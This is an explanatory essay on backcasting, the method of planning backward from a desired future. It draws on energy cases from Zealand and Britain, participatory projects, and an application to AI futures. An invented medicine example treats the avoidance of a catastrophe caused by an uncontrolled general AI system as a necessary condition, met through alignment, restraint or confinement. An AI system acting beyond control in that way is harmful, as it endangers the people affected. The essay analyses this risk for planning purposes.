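# Backcasting: working backward from a desirable future to the conditions it requires, and its use on AI futures

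## What backcasting is and where it came from

Backcasting is a planning method in which people first describe a future they want, at a stated date, and then work backward to what must happen for it to come about. Energy analysts developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, sustainability planners took it up in the 1990s, and government offices now publish guides to it. The guide from New Zealand's DPMC, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a workshop in which participants start from a desired future, list the changes it would need, test and refine that list, choose a pathway from the present, and set out the key steps, events and decisions on a timeline. The described future is the end state, and anything that must hold for a pathway to reach it is a condition. (Statisticians use the word "backcasting" for estimating unknown past values from later data, which is a different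 thing.)

Backcasting is easiest to understand by comparing it with its alternatives. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) works through a detailed example, energy use in 2050 in the Region of Zealand, which covers 17 municipalities in eastern Denmark. A forecaster asks what will happen. In a baseline projection, the region's energy demand nearly doubles, from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 petajoules by 2050.

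Exploratory scenarios start from the present and describe what could happen, and people usually write several at once. The British government's Foresight programme combined two scales, social values (from community to consumerism) and governance (from autonomy to interdependence), to produce four national futures with names such as World Markets and Local Stewardship. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) describes how these futures came to underlie British energy policy. Applying the same two scales to Zealand would give four stories about its energy use, none of them identified as the goal.

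A normative scenario starts from a goal, and its author asks how people could meet it. Damsø and colleagues set the goal that by 2050 Zealand would run entirely on renewable energy from its own territory. They estimated that 129 petajoules of renewable energy would be available to the region that year, excluding imported biomass because growing it might do damage elsewhere. A demand of 187 petajoules would exceed that supply by 58. Efficiency and savings measures could reduce demand to 75 petajoules, which the supply could meet, although conversion losses would narrow the margin. The savings are therefore a condition of reaching the goal. The goal also depends on municipalities, utilities and state agencies carrying out the plan, because the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning.

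Much of the literature distinguishes exploratory scenarios from normative ones. Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, compared 13 attempts to classify scenario methods and found that several depend on whether the author presents a future as possible or as preferable. Mander and colleagues call the distinction artificial in some respects, since everyone who writes a scenario brings values to the work. Use of the Foresight axes supports their point, because users frequently equated strong environmental values with community values, though a person can hold strong environmental values without being community-minded. People who write normative scenarios at least state their preferences at the start, where others can dispute them.

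### From soft energy paths to a named method

People planned from goals before the word "backcasting" existed. In the 1960s Erich Jantsch, a writer on technological forecasting, distinguished exploratory from "normative" forecasting, and cited the Apollo space programme as an example of technology developed toward a set goal. French state planners had a similar tradition, *la prospective*. Pierre Massé, who brought it into the national plan for 1960–65, wrote, in Hughes's translation, of making "desirable ends a powerful enough lever to act on the present".

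Backcasting came out of an argument about energy after the oil shock of 1973. In "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1976), the American physicist Amory Lovins compared two paths for the United States. On the hard path, the country would keep expanding supply, building large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet growing demand for electricity. On the soft path, it would use energy far more efficiently and move to renewable sources, with fossil fuels as a bridge. Lovins thought the country could not keep both paths open for long, because each power station and transmission line built for the hard path would make the soft one less attainable. He arrived at the soft path by starting from a low-energy future and asking what would lead there. Lovins called this "backwards-looking analysis", according to Quist's *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), the fullest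 history of the method.

The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the method its lasting name in *Energy backcasting* (1982), where he proposed that analysts set policy goals first and then determine how to meet them. He turned Lovins's principles into six steps, centred on a model of the whole economy in the final year and an energy demand scenario that had to agree with it. Robinson wanted analysts to compare backcasts of different energy futures, not to draw up blueprints. The comparison would show policy-makers how feasible each future was and what social, environmental and political consequences it would have.

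*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) then revised the procedure and extended the method beyond energy to problems of environment and development, over horizons of 20 to 100 years. Robinson wrote that backcasting is distinctively concerned with "how desirable futures can be attained" rather than with which futures are likely. He added that planners could also start from an undesirable future and ask how to avoid it.

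### The case against the forecasts

The energy forecasts of the 1970s extended past trends. They showed consumption rising fast, and only large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants seemed adequate to supply it. Such forecasts were unlikely to be right over several decades. Quist regards traditional forecasting as reliable only in the short term, and only for well-defined and fairly stable systems such as existing markets. The greater fault was circularity. As Mander and colleagues summarise Lovins's reasoning, future energy demand results from present policy decisions. If those decisions are based on a forecast of demand, the forecast helps determine the demand it is meant to predict.

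A forecast can help bring about what it predicts by guiding investment. A utility that expects demand to double orders power stations, which are expensive and take years to build. Once they are built, the utility needs customers for their output, so it has good reason to encourage consumption and little reason to help anyone insulate a house. Consumption rises, and the forecast looks sound. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained*, a page from an open course, describes the same loop for roads. An agency projects 50% more traffic over ten years and builds more road capacity, which tends to make the projection come true. If the agency had instead set out to reduce traffic by 20%, it would have considered quite different measures.

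A forecast can also hold back a technology. The founder of New Energy Finance, a research firm, complained in RenewEconomy that for years the International Energy Agency and its American counterpart had expected modern renewables to supply less than one percent of the world's electricity even decades ahead. He called such forecasts "self-reinforcing" because, he argued, they deter serious politicians and investors from backing the technology. He had a professional interest in renewables, and he did not measure how much investment the forecasts deterred.

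Australia's experience supports one part of the objection but is evidence against the other. The Conversation's *Inaccurate energy forecasts are costing us the earth* describes how electricity forecasters there projected demand from its past correlation with weather, income, prices and economic activity. They missed the improving efficiency of appliances and buildings, so their forecasts were too high, and billions went into infrastructure that turned out to be unnecessary. The forecasts steered investment, as Lovins would have expected, but demand did not reach the predicted level. A forecast can help bring about the demand it predicts, but it doesn't always do so.

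The argument probably needs only the first half. When a forecast determines what a country builds, adopting the forecast is already a policy choice. The people who adopt it may not notice they have made that choice, whereas backcasting requires them to write it down.

### When the method fits

Backcasting does not suit every planning problem. The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg described when to use it in "Essence of Backcasting" (1996), and later writers still rely on his account. As Quist reports it, the method is most useful for a complex and persistent problem that requires major change, when dominant trends are part of the problem and markets do not deal satisfactorily with externalities (costs that fall on people outside the transaction). The horizon must also be long enough for people to develop real alternatives. Backcasting is therefore better suited to climate change, which meets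 all of these conditions, than to planning next winter's electricity supply, which meets hardly any.

The test about trends matters most, because an analyst who extends a trend that is itself the problem will project a somewhat larger version of that problem. Dreborg added that planners' own sense of what is possible or reasonable may be a major obstacle to change, and he wanted scenarios to widen that sense. But a planner who has learned to doubt obstacles may also underrate the real ones.

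Backcasting still uses forecasts. Zealand's planners learned that savings were indispensable only by comparing a projection of 187 petajoules with the supply. In 2000, two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, made such a comparison a formal step. They proposed checking the best available forecasts against the desired vision, and backcasting if the vision looks unlikely to come about on its own. They also wanted to use ordinary forecasting models to test the measures along the route.

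Another, less often mentioned limit is that the backcasting literature mostly deals with problems that analysis can do much to resolve, according to The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012), a consultancy's blog post. For example, political support for an energy policy may be very uncertain, but scientists and engineers can determine objectively whether the necessary steps are feasible. The post also notes that people agree more easily about the distant future, where policies don't yet have political consequences. Agreement on an end state may therefore be worth less than it seems in the workshop.

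From the 1990s the method developed differently from country to country. In Sweden, it was used in analytical studies of transport and energy. *Backcasting* (Holmberg and Robert, 2000) also presented it as a framework for strategic planning toward sustainability, and companies used it this way. In the Netherlands, from the early 1990s, a government programme for sustainable technology involved companies, researchers and public interest groups in the work. In Canada, *Sustainability as a Problem of Design* (Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues) reported on a five-year project in the Georgia Basin, the region around Vancouver, in which residents and officials built scenarios with the help of computer models. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006), a methodological paper from the same project, conceded that backcasting is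 often only weakly linked to present policy-making, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to connect a distant future with present decisions.

### Conditional claims about AI

People have recently begun to apply backcasting to artificial intelligence. The futures they describe often include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Whether such a future is good depends heavily on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is very capable. It also depends on AI governance, which consists of the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that direct how people build and use AI.

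Much of this work is done under the name "existential hope", the view that very good long-run futures deserve study alongside existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute introduced the phrase in a short 2015 report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions*. As a counterpart to existential catastrophe, they borrowed Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe" for an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. They defined existential hope as the chance of such an event. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, later used the name for a programme of workshops, contests and courses in which participants work backward from good futures with AI.

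AI is a reasonable candidate for backcasting by Dreborg's tests. The problem is complex, many people regard the present trend as part of it, and markets do not price the risks well. The time horizon may not fit, since Robinson had 20 to 100 years in mind and many who work on AI expect AGI sooner than that. The Danish planners could also compare 187 petajoules with 129 and see that something had to change, but nobody has a comparable unit for alignment.

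A careful promise about what AI will do for people is a claim that the benefit will follow if stated conditions are met. For example, a researcher might write that AI could end most infectious disease by 2050, provided that developers learn to align very capable systems and that governments stop any one group from using them to seize power. A journalist might shorten this, and a fundraiser might shorten it again, until all that is left is that AI will end most infectious disease by 2050. The conditions get cut because they take up most of the sentence, and without them a claim about what would follow from certain achievements becomes a forecast, even if nobody lied.

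Something similar has happened in energy policy, to people who were using backcasting. In 2000 Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, proposed that the country cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, as its fair share of the effort to hold the atmospheric concentration at about 550 parts per million. The figure rested on national emissions inventories, which leave out international aviation and shipping, as the Commission acknowledged. The government's 2006 Energy Review and its draft Climate Change Bill nevertheless endorsed 60% as the fair contribution. Mander and colleagues point out that a 60% cut that excludes aircraft and ships does not correspond to 550 parts per million. The Commission described energy systems for 2050 that met the target but did not describe the full transition to them, and working backward from those systems would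 not have corrected the omission.

Still, there is some reason to expect backcasting to help. Anyone describing a self-sufficient Zealand in 2050 has to explain how demand fell to 75 petajoules, or the numbers don't add up. If a good AI future were tied to alignment and governance in the same way, with someone responsible for each step and a date for completing it, people repeating the promise of that future might find those requirements harder to leave out. But a writer can also state that researchers solved alignment in 2035 and move on to the cured diseases. Does working backward make the requirements harder to drop, or does it only give people a more detailed picture of the future they already hoped for?

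## Describing the end state

When planners describe the end state, they decide which conditions they will later have to explain and which they can assume. Robinson's 1990 procedure makes many of these decisions explicit. It remains a common starting point. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) report in *Consolidating backcasting* that many researchers have applied it or adapted it to their own projects.

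### Robinson's six steps

Analysts first take a problem and determine the study's objectives. For Zealand, the objective would be to find out whether the region could run on its own renewable energy by 2050. They then turn the objectives into goals, targets and constraints. The goal would be a fully renewable supply, the target would be to reach it by 2050, and a constraint would rule out some ways of doing so, such as burning imported biomass. Robinson wanted analysts to set goals and constraints for both the system and its surroundings.

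In the third step, analysts use statistics to describe how the system works now, including the materials that flow through it. For Zealand, this description includes energy demand in 2008. In the fourth step, they specify the exogenous variables, which affect the system but which nobody inside it controls. For a Danish region, these include the prices of oil and wind turbines. The analysts choose a value for each variable and treat it as given in the scenario.

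In the fifth step, analysts build the scenario from what they have assembled so far. It describes how the system works at the end date, and they rework it until it is physically consistent, so that demand in 2050 does not exceed supply. In the sixth step, impact analysis, they work out the scenario's social, economic and environmental effects, whether it is feasible, and what policies it implies. If the effects are unacceptable, they revise the scenario and repeat the analysis.

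Analysts consider feasibility late in this sequence. They may reject a scenario because nobody could build it, but they do not discard a goal at the start because it looks unlikely. Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, reviewed 118 publications on backcasting and on prefiguration, the activist practice of living now as one would in the desired society. They welcome that both put desirability before feasibility, the reverse of conventional planning, but concede that a backcast can end in wishful thinking. Robinson's sixth step offers some protection, though an analyst who set the price of turbines in the fourth step may never have to explain how they would reach that price.

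### A detailed picture or a set of principles

Many national energy studies fix the end state by describing it in detail. Mander and colleagues did this for Britain, using a method adapted from Robinson's. Britain then used the equivalent of about 170 million tonnes of oil a year. The researchers chose four levels of consumption for 2050, from 90 to 330 million tonnes, and at first wrote two end states for each. They described all eight using eleven variables, including the role of nuclear power, the use of hydrogen and the availability of fossil fuel. Their only explicit constraint was the official 60% cut in emissions. They also wanted energy specialists to find the range credible, so they made some judgement of feasibility from the start.

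The advantage of such a picture, as in Zealand, is that readers can check whether its numbers add up. A future in which Britain uses 330 million tonnes and still cuts emissions by 60% requires an enormous low-carbon energy supply.

People mostly overlook the things that a detailed picture of the future leaves out. Britain's 60% target, for example, excluded international aviation. Government analysts estimated that it would add between 14 and 21 million tonnes of carbon by 2050, but still left it out of their modelling. Their energy system was complete without it. The route to the end state is also easy to overlook, as it was in the Royal Commission's scenarios.

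The Natural Step, a non-profit organisation that began in Sweden, has planners start from principles instead. Holmberg and Robèrt (2000), in *Backcasting from non-overlapping sustainability principles*, wanted principles that do not overlap and are general enough to coordinate different sectors of society. The Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development*, written by the developers of this approach, lists four weaknesses of planning toward a scenario without such principles. Large groups may find it hard to agree on the details of a distant future. Technology and culture change, so planners may commit themselves too early. It is difficult to know whether a given scenario is sustainable, and to compare plans based on different scenarios. The *Framework* likens a good planner to a chess player, who does not decide at the opening where each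 piece will stand at checkmate. A vast number of positions count as checkmate, and the player needs only to know what defines it.

To find their principles, they asked by what basic mechanisms human activity damages nature and society, and then negated each mechanism. The result is a definition of a sustainable society:

1. Concentrations of substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals, do not systematically increase in nature.
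2. Concentrations of substances that society produces, such as CFCs, do not systematically increase in nature.
3. Physical degradation of nature, for example through overfishing or large-scale clear-cutting, does not systematically increase.
4. People do not live under conditions that systematically undermine their capacity to meet their needs, such as abuses of political and economic power.

Companies including Ikea and the carpet maker Interface have used the approach, which has four steps, known as A-B-C-D. In A, participants learn the principles and adopt them as their definition of success. In B, they compare their present activities with the principles and note the breaches. A company that makes carpet fibre from oil, for instance, would list that as a breach of the first principle. In C, they imagine products and practices that would comply, and in D, they decide what to do first,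 preferring steps that later ones can build on. The Natural Step's German branch has participants form their vision at the start, before they analyse the present.

Planners who work from principles can easily overlook quantities. All four principles are prohibitions, and none specifies an amount or a date. Two neighbouring regions could each draw up a compliant plan that relied on wood from the same forest, and only a calculation would show that the forest cannot supply both. The list of principles may also be incomplete. Robèrt (2019) writes that any vision within these boundary conditions is sustainable, which requires the conditions to be sufficient. The Alliance claims only that the principles come as close as possible to meeting its criteria, one of which is sufficiency.

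In a 1982 passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Robinson warned of vagueness, "where everything looks feasible over a long enough time-horizon", and of a rigidity that leads to recommendations like five-year plans. A planner who has only principles is closer to vagueness, while one who has a detailed picture is closer to rigidity. Saglietti and colleagues advise energy planners to separate ends from means. "No fossil carbon emissions" is an end, and switching from oil to biofuels is one means to it. If planners include biofuels in the end state, they choose that means before comparing it with others.

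Holmberg co-wrote both the 2000 paper and the 2026 review. In the review, he and his colleagues describe the principles as something participants negotiate, whereas Robèrt treats them as fixed boundaries. Negotiation raises the question of who the participants are.

### Who chooses the future

In the early energy studies, experts set the goals. Robinson did not specify in 1990 who should set them. Some researchers later brought in companies and citizens, partly to win their commitment and partly, as Kishita and colleagues note, to make the results more legitimate. Robinson went further in 2003 with what he called "second generation" backcasting, in which participants arrive at a desired future during the work instead of receiving one at the outset. They do this by trying out choices, looking at the consequences and changing their minds.

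Canada's Georgia Basin Futures Project, whose budget Environment Canada put at $6 million, involved the public in describing the end state. Its main tool was QUEST, a computer model that its designers wanted to feel like a game. Users first picked one of four global scenarios, which set regional inputs such as population growth. Facilitators typically asked them to pick the most likely scenario, because people in the Georgia Basin cannot control world trade or oil prices. Users then made choices about the region itself, including transport, housing density, forestry, taxes and diet, and for these the facilitators asked what they preferred. QUEST calculated the consequences over forty years. For example, cleaner fuel for power stations might reduce emissions per person but eliminate jobs in extracting energy resources.

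So participants used forecasting for what they could not control and backcasting for the rest. Some were disappointed to find how much the outside world affected their region. Robinson and colleagues had chosen a forty-year horizon because most buildings, power stations and other long-lived equipment would need replacing in that time. The horizon also suited the participants, who said that a hundred years was too far ahead to interest them.

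The researchers deliberately let users decide much of human behaviour, so that users could explore unlikely but desirable futures. Users could choose less driving, for example, and QUEST would calculate the effects, but not what would lead people to drive less. Robinson and colleagues found that much of the important learning came after the group had finished its scenario, when people discussed how to bring it about.

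Participants changed their minds less than the theory calls for. Groups spent much of a half-day workshop answering background questions and debating six to ten choices, and QUEST took about four minutes to generate each scenario. Groups rarely produced more than one scenario, with perhaps one or two revisions.

A future that emerges from a workshop depends on who attended. In one of the project's three municipal case studies, the officials who dealt with the researchers did not want the public or other officials to take part. Several members of the research team also worried that participants might choose an unsustainable future without any warning from the team or QUEST. The team decided to let participants be the judges. It held that sustainability is what emerges when people who understand the consequences discuss possible futures, so experts have no separate correct answer to check the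 result against. The researchers admitted that QUEST's structure strongly influenced what participants concluded, and the decision did not fully settle the dispute within the team.

Their reply is a fair answer to the objection that the public will choose badly. The futures experts choose also depend on who takes part, and usually fewer people do. But the reply does not help the residents whom officials excluded, however well informed the discussion was. Comparing many groups would help more, because a preference that recurs among very different people depends little on who was invited to any one group. The researchers had planned to collect a large database of scenarios, partly from a web version of QUEST. They withdrew that version after several months because people could not follow it without live help, and the project ended with several dozen scenarios.

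The people who build the model also influence the outcome, whether or not they attend. Partners in the project cared about poverty, equity and crime, but the team struggled to model these issues because researchers don't understand their causes well. A group using QUEST could therefore learn a good deal about how its preferred future would affect the region's air, but much less about the effects on poor people there.

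### Stipulated and derived conditions

Suppose planners describe a country in 2050 whose electricity comes from wind and sunlight, and their description includes the sentence "storage is cheap". Cheap storage is then a stipulated condition, which means the planners have written it into the end state and nobody has to explain how it came about.

The same fact could appear as a derived condition. The planners would ask what such a country needs on a windless winter night, and find that this pathway requires storage on a very large scale at a price people will pay. They would then explain how storage became cheap. For example, the energy ministry might fund research on new kinds of battery until 2032, a regulator might require grid companies to buy a set amount of storage from 2030, and manufacturers might halve their costs by 2040 as those orders let them build larger factories.

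Stipulating that storage is cheap at least shows readers that the scenario relies on it, so they can object. If the planners had never thought about windless nights, readers would have had no such clue. But the stipulation includes no steps, date or actor, so if storage is still expensive in 2040, nobody has missed a deadline and nobody in particular has failed. A journalist summarising the scenario can also cut the stipulation without damaging the rest, because no other part refers to it. In the derived version, the ministry, the regulator and the manufacturers all have work to do because the scenario needs cheap storage, so the summary would have to leave them out as well.

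Wilson and colleagues work through a similar case in which every roof has solar panels. They trace this future back to research on better panels, an expansion of domestic manufacturing, and fiscal incentives for fitting panels to new homes, then restate these steps as objectives, such as "maximise R&D effort". This goes well beyond stipulating that panels are everywhere, but the conditions are only partly derived, because an instruction to maximise something does not specify an amount, a deadline, or who must carry it out.

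Planners also have to stop deriving conditions at some point and assume something. Cheap storage may depend on a subsidy, the subsidy on a parliamentary majority, and the majority on voters. Robinson's exogenous variables are a reasonable place to stop, though which variables are exogenous depends on who is planning. The Georgia Basin's participants could choose what their neighbours would eat in forty years, although that was hardly theirs to decide. Zealand's municipalities can do little about the world price of batteries, so "storage is cheap" is a fair premise for them. The European Union can do much more about the price, so assuming cheap storage in a European scenario would skip decisions that the planners' own institutions have to make. Similarly, telling AI developers in a contest on AI futures to assume that someone had solved alignment would skip decisions that the developers have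 to make.

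## Deriving, dating and assigning the conditions

When planners derive a condition instead of writing it into the end state, they claim that the future they want cannot come about without it. Zealand's energy savings are such a condition, because no mix of local wind, sunlight and biomass could meet the projected demand.

Working backward usually doesn't show that a goal requires the conditions it finds. A planner starts from the goal, thinks of something that would bring it about, asks what would bring that about in turn, and stops on reaching the present. If the reasoning is sound, the conditions are jointly sufficient, which means that the goal follows if they all hold, but any one of them may be unnecessary. Someone planning a trip to Paris backward from the Gare du Nord will find that she needs a train ticket, even though she could get to Paris by plane.

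### Necessary conditions

A condition is necessary only if every feasible pathway contains it. In the notation of sets, let P be the feasible pathways to a goal G, and let C(p) be the set of conditions on which a pathway p relies. The necessary conditions N(G) are the ones that appear in all of these sets, which is to say their intersection:

N(G) = ⋂ C(p), taken over every pathway p in P

One pathway gives planners a list of conditions that the goal may require. If they have described the pathway fully, the list includes everything the goal does require, but it may also include much that is dispensable. Each further pathway they find can shorten the list but not lengthen it. Planners who stop after one pathway will usually overstate what the goal requires.

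A Swedish thesis, *Sustainability goals combining social and environmental aspects*, compares four backcasts of land use in Sweden that all reach zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2060. Anything that appears in one backcast but not another is unnecessary for the target, at least if both are feasible. Swedes could then choose among the backcasts on other grounds, and the thesis checks each for conflicts with other sustainability goals.

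Another way to test whether a condition is necessary is to remove it and write out what happens. South Africans did something like this in the Mont Fleur scenarios in the early 1990s, as apartheid was ending. Politicians, activists, academics and business people wrote four stories about the country's next ten years. Three ended badly because of political or economic failures, and in the fourth an inclusive settlement and cautious economic policy led to long-term growth. The participants still disagreed about details of the successful story, but they largely agreed on its broad preconditions. Hughes considers the bad pathways as informative as the good one. The participants worked forward from the present, but a backcaster can use the same technique.

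Planners may also find no pathway at all. *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies* (van Vliet and Kok, 2013) describes ten workshops. In one, people from around Lake Peipsi, on Estonia's border with Russia, could not think of a way to reduce the lake's average phosphorus concentration below 0.04 milligrams per litre. When P is empty, the formula makes every condition necessary, which is useless as advice. But the participants learned that they had either set the goal too high or not yet thought of what would achieve it.

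### An illustration: halving deaths from infectious disease

Suppose the goal is for AI-assisted medicine to halve the world's annual deaths from infectious disease by 2045. This example and its numbers are invented. Researchers might reach the goal in three ways. They could use narrow tools, which each do one job, such as predicting a protein's shape or finding tuberculosis on an X-ray. They could use supervised agents, which plan and carry out long series of experiments but need a person's approval for any step with serious consequences. Or they could hand whole research programmes to general autonomous systems that work with little supervision.

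| Condition | Narrow tools | Supervised agents | General autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatments pass trials and health services deliver them | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Enough scientists are available to combine the tools' results | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reviewers understand the agents' work well enough to stop a bad step | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Developers align general autonomous agents | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
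| No uncontrolled general system causes a catastrophe | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Narrow tools could halve these deaths, so the goal does not require the alignment of general agents. A planner who considered only general autonomous systems would wrongly conclude that it does. The conditions required with either kind of system are the medical ones in the top row and the absence of a catastrophe in the bottom row.

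The bottom row applies even to narrow tools. A program that reads X-rays is not going to seize a power grid, but the scientists using it do not control what other people build. If another developer releases a general system that nobody can control, and it causes a catastrophe in 2038, health services will not be able to deliver vaccines in 2039. This is the condition that advocates of narrow tools will most easily forget, because no step in their own programme corresponds to it.

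People could meet this condition in more than one way. Developers could align the general systems they build, or they could exercise restraint, with nobody building or releasing such systems until someone knows how to control them. Restraint would need AI governance to maintain it, since one developer who ignored it could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Perhaps developers could also confine a system they had failed to align. Neither alignment nor restraint is therefore necessary by itself, but the goal requires some combination of such measures to cover every general system anyone builds.

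I think this condition is worth stating because the plan's own participants affect the danger. The companies that supply medical AI may be the ones building general systems, and the money and prestige they earn from medicine may help them build those systems sooner. Halving deaths by 2045 also requires that no asteroid strikes and no nuclear war breaks out, but nobody lists those conditions in a plan for vaccines, whose participants don't affect them.

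The table also depends on what counts as feasible. Someone who doubts that narrow tools could halve deaths by 2045 will remove that column, and the goal then requires either competent reviewers or aligned general agents. People may disagree about whether medical progress needs alignment because they disagree about how much narrow tools can do, and evidence from medicine can help settle that second question.

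### When planners mistake a habit for a law

Planners can make a condition look necessary by wrongly ruling out other pathways. *Determinism and backcasting in future studies* (Höjer and Mattsson, 2000) criticises several popular ways of thinking about the future, drawing mainly on transport research. These include looking for cycles in the history of technology, and assuming that transport and communication grow together or that the time people spend travelling stays constant.

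A backcaster who treats a past regularity as a law will not look for pathways that break it. For example, people have so far spent a constant amount of time travelling. If this were a law, faster trains would only make people travel farther, so every pathway to less travel would have to keep journeys slow. But if it is only a habit, people might also shorten their journeys by living closer to work, and slow journeys would not be a necessary condition.

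Hughes recounts a similar dispute over *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which MIT researchers modelled what would happen when economic growth reached the planet's limits. The economist Christopher Freeman objected that they had left technical progress out of parts of their model, and that including it would postpone the predicted catastrophes indefinitely. The modellers accused their critics of unfounded optimism about technology. Each side's view of whether avoiding collapse required an end to growth depended on what it had assumed about technical progress before the modelling started.

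In the medicine example, the corresponding assumption is that someone will always build whatever system can be built. Anyone who treats this as a law must rule out restraint, which leaves only alignment or confinement to prevent a catastrophe. The assumption may be correct, since competition between companies and between states is strong, but it is a prediction about what people will choose, and a planner should record it as one.

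Backcasters can also make the opposite mistake of treating everything as a choice, when some things are fixed over the period in question. Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, separated "pre-determined" elements of the future from uncertain ones and concluded that a reduction in oil supply was almost certain. Hughes points out that Wack could be so sure because he was studying one market over a short period and could assume that the main actors' motives would not change. A planner looking ahead to 2045 can seldom assume that motives will stay the same.

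### Trying the same goal in several worlds

A single backcast makes planners depend on one set of assumptions about the surrounding world. To reduce this dependence, Van Vliet and Kok had participants backcast the same goal several times, each time within a different exploratory scenario. They tested this method in ten workshops in 2009 and 2010, as part of a European project on fresh water. Each workshop had about 15 to 20 participants from government, business, research and other fields.

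The participants had already helped write four scenarios for 2050. In Economy First, markets and global trade drive events. In Policy Rules, governments eventually coordinate strong environmental policy across Europe. In Fortress Europe, the continent closes its borders and tries to feed and supply itself, with little concern for nature. In Sustainability Eventually, people move slowly toward local self-government and lower consumption.

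Each workshop agreed on one goal for 2050, such as enough water for farming. Small groups of participants each took a scenario and listed its obstacles and opportunities. They placed milestones between 2050 and the present, then added actions that would overcome the obstacles and reach the milestones. The organisers called an action robust if groups had proposed it in every scenario, and some workshops also counted actions that participants thought would work in every scenario.

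Backcasts set in the imagined world of Fortress Europe contained 11.7 obstacles on average, compared with 6.8 in that of Policy Rules. A third of the Fortress Europe obstacles were economic, because few people in that world would pay for clean water. Participants disliked having to pursue a goal in a world hostile to it, and some wanted to change the goal to suit the scenario. According to van Vliet and Kok, participants grew enthusiastic once they found solutions that would work even in that world.

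The ten workshops produced 130 strategies and identified 59 robust ones, between two and twelve in each place where participants looked for them. No strategy was robust in all ten places. Taxes, subsidies and investment programmes came closest, appearing in six, although the measures and their purposes differed between places. More specific proposals, such as a cross-border water commission for the Baltic, appeared only once. In the medicine example, "prevent a catastrophe" likewise belongs to every pathway because it is so general, and it becomes useful to a planner only when someone chooses a particular way of doing it.

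The test was weaker in practice than designed. Only three of the ten workshops gave each of the four scenarios its own backcast. Two used a single scenario, because they lacked time and their participants considered Sustainability Eventually the only desirable world. Only one of these two went on to discuss whether its strategies would work in the other three scenarios. Testing a strategy against two scenarios is also less demanding than testing it against four. The participants judged robustness by discussion, without a model to check whether an action would have the effect they expected.

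An action can be robust, meaning that it would help in every future considered, without being necessary for the goal, even when the test is thorough. Two workshops found the development of environmentally friendly tourism robust, but a river can be clean without it. Planners who cannot tell which future is coming have good reason to prefer robust actions, but they should not tell the public that the goal depends on those actions.

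The method is perhaps most useful for exposing an assumption that underlies a whole plan. Van Vliet and Kok describe an exercise in which Svenfelt and colleagues collected proposed environmental actions by questionnaire and checked them against four scenarios. The vast majority would work only in the two scenarios where governments regulated heavily. An AI plan in which regulators inspect every large system could easily fail in the same way. Repeating the backcast for a world where governments compete to attract developers would show whether it does.

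### Dating a condition

For each condition, planners need to know when work on it must begin. The basic rule is a subtraction:

latest start = target date − lead time

Suppose fossil-fuel power plants last 40 years and a country's emissions must be zero by 2050. A plant that opened in 2010 can run for its full life. The owner of a plant that opened later must close it early or fit carbon capture, equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust. (This equipment usually misses some of the gas, so a strict zero would also require removing the rest from the air.) If planning and construction take five years, utilities had until 2005, 45 years before the target, to order plants that could run for their full lives without carbon capture.

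Backcasting suits decisions about things that last, such as roads, railways and airports. Åkerman (2011) applied it to transport, including international aviation, in *Transport systems meeting climate targets*. Policies also need dates. *Backcasting as a tool to develop a sustainable transport scenario* reports a pilot study for the Dutch environment ministry that assumed emission cuts of 80 to 90%. The researchers described packages of policy instruments, each with a timetable for carrying it out.

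When steps must follow one another, their lead times add up. Suppose the goal is to halve deaths by 2045, and health services need six years to deliver new vaccines and drugs widely enough to do so. Regulators must then approve them by 2039. If trials and approval take seven years, the candidates must be ready by 2032, and if finding them takes three years, research must begin by 2029. On the pathway that relies on general autonomous systems, developers would therefore need to have aligned such systems by 2029.

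When steps can proceed at the same time, only the longest affects the date. If a vaccine factory takes four years to build, a company can build it during the seven years of trials and approval without delaying anything. The schedule also shows where speed would help most. If AI reduced the search for candidates from three years to one, the latest start would move from 2029 to 2031. Cutting trials and approval from seven years to four would gain three years instead of two, but regulators would have to agree.

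Lead times are uncertain, so a planner who sets the start date by subtracting a median estimate from the deadline has about an even chance of being late. Subtracting a long estimate is safer, particularly for research, where nobody knows in advance how many attempts a solution will take. The resulting date is the latest acceptable start, and it is better to begin earlier.

Some conditions have no fixed date. In the example, alignment by 2029 is soon enough for the medical schedule, but for safety it must come before anyone lets a general system act without supervision. If a developer does that in 2028, alignment in 2029 is too late to prevent a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe also has to last for the entire period. Planners can put alignment for medicine on a timeline, but for the safety conditions they need to name the event that alignment must precede, or the years over which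 a safeguard must hold.

### How likely the whole pathway is

Suppose a pathway consists of five conditions, and each has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If a pathway requires five conditions, and each has an 80% chance of being met given that the earlier ones were met, the pathway has about a one in three chance of succeeding. This calculation does not assume that the conditions are independent, because each probability depends on the earlier successes. A detailed story about the pathway may still make it seem much more likely.

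The figure also depends on how finely the planner divides the pathway into steps. If someone splits one of the five steps into three smaller ones and assigns 80% to each, the pathway's estimated chance drops to about 21%. Without new evidence, the three smaller steps should together have the same 80% chance as the original, which means about 93% each.

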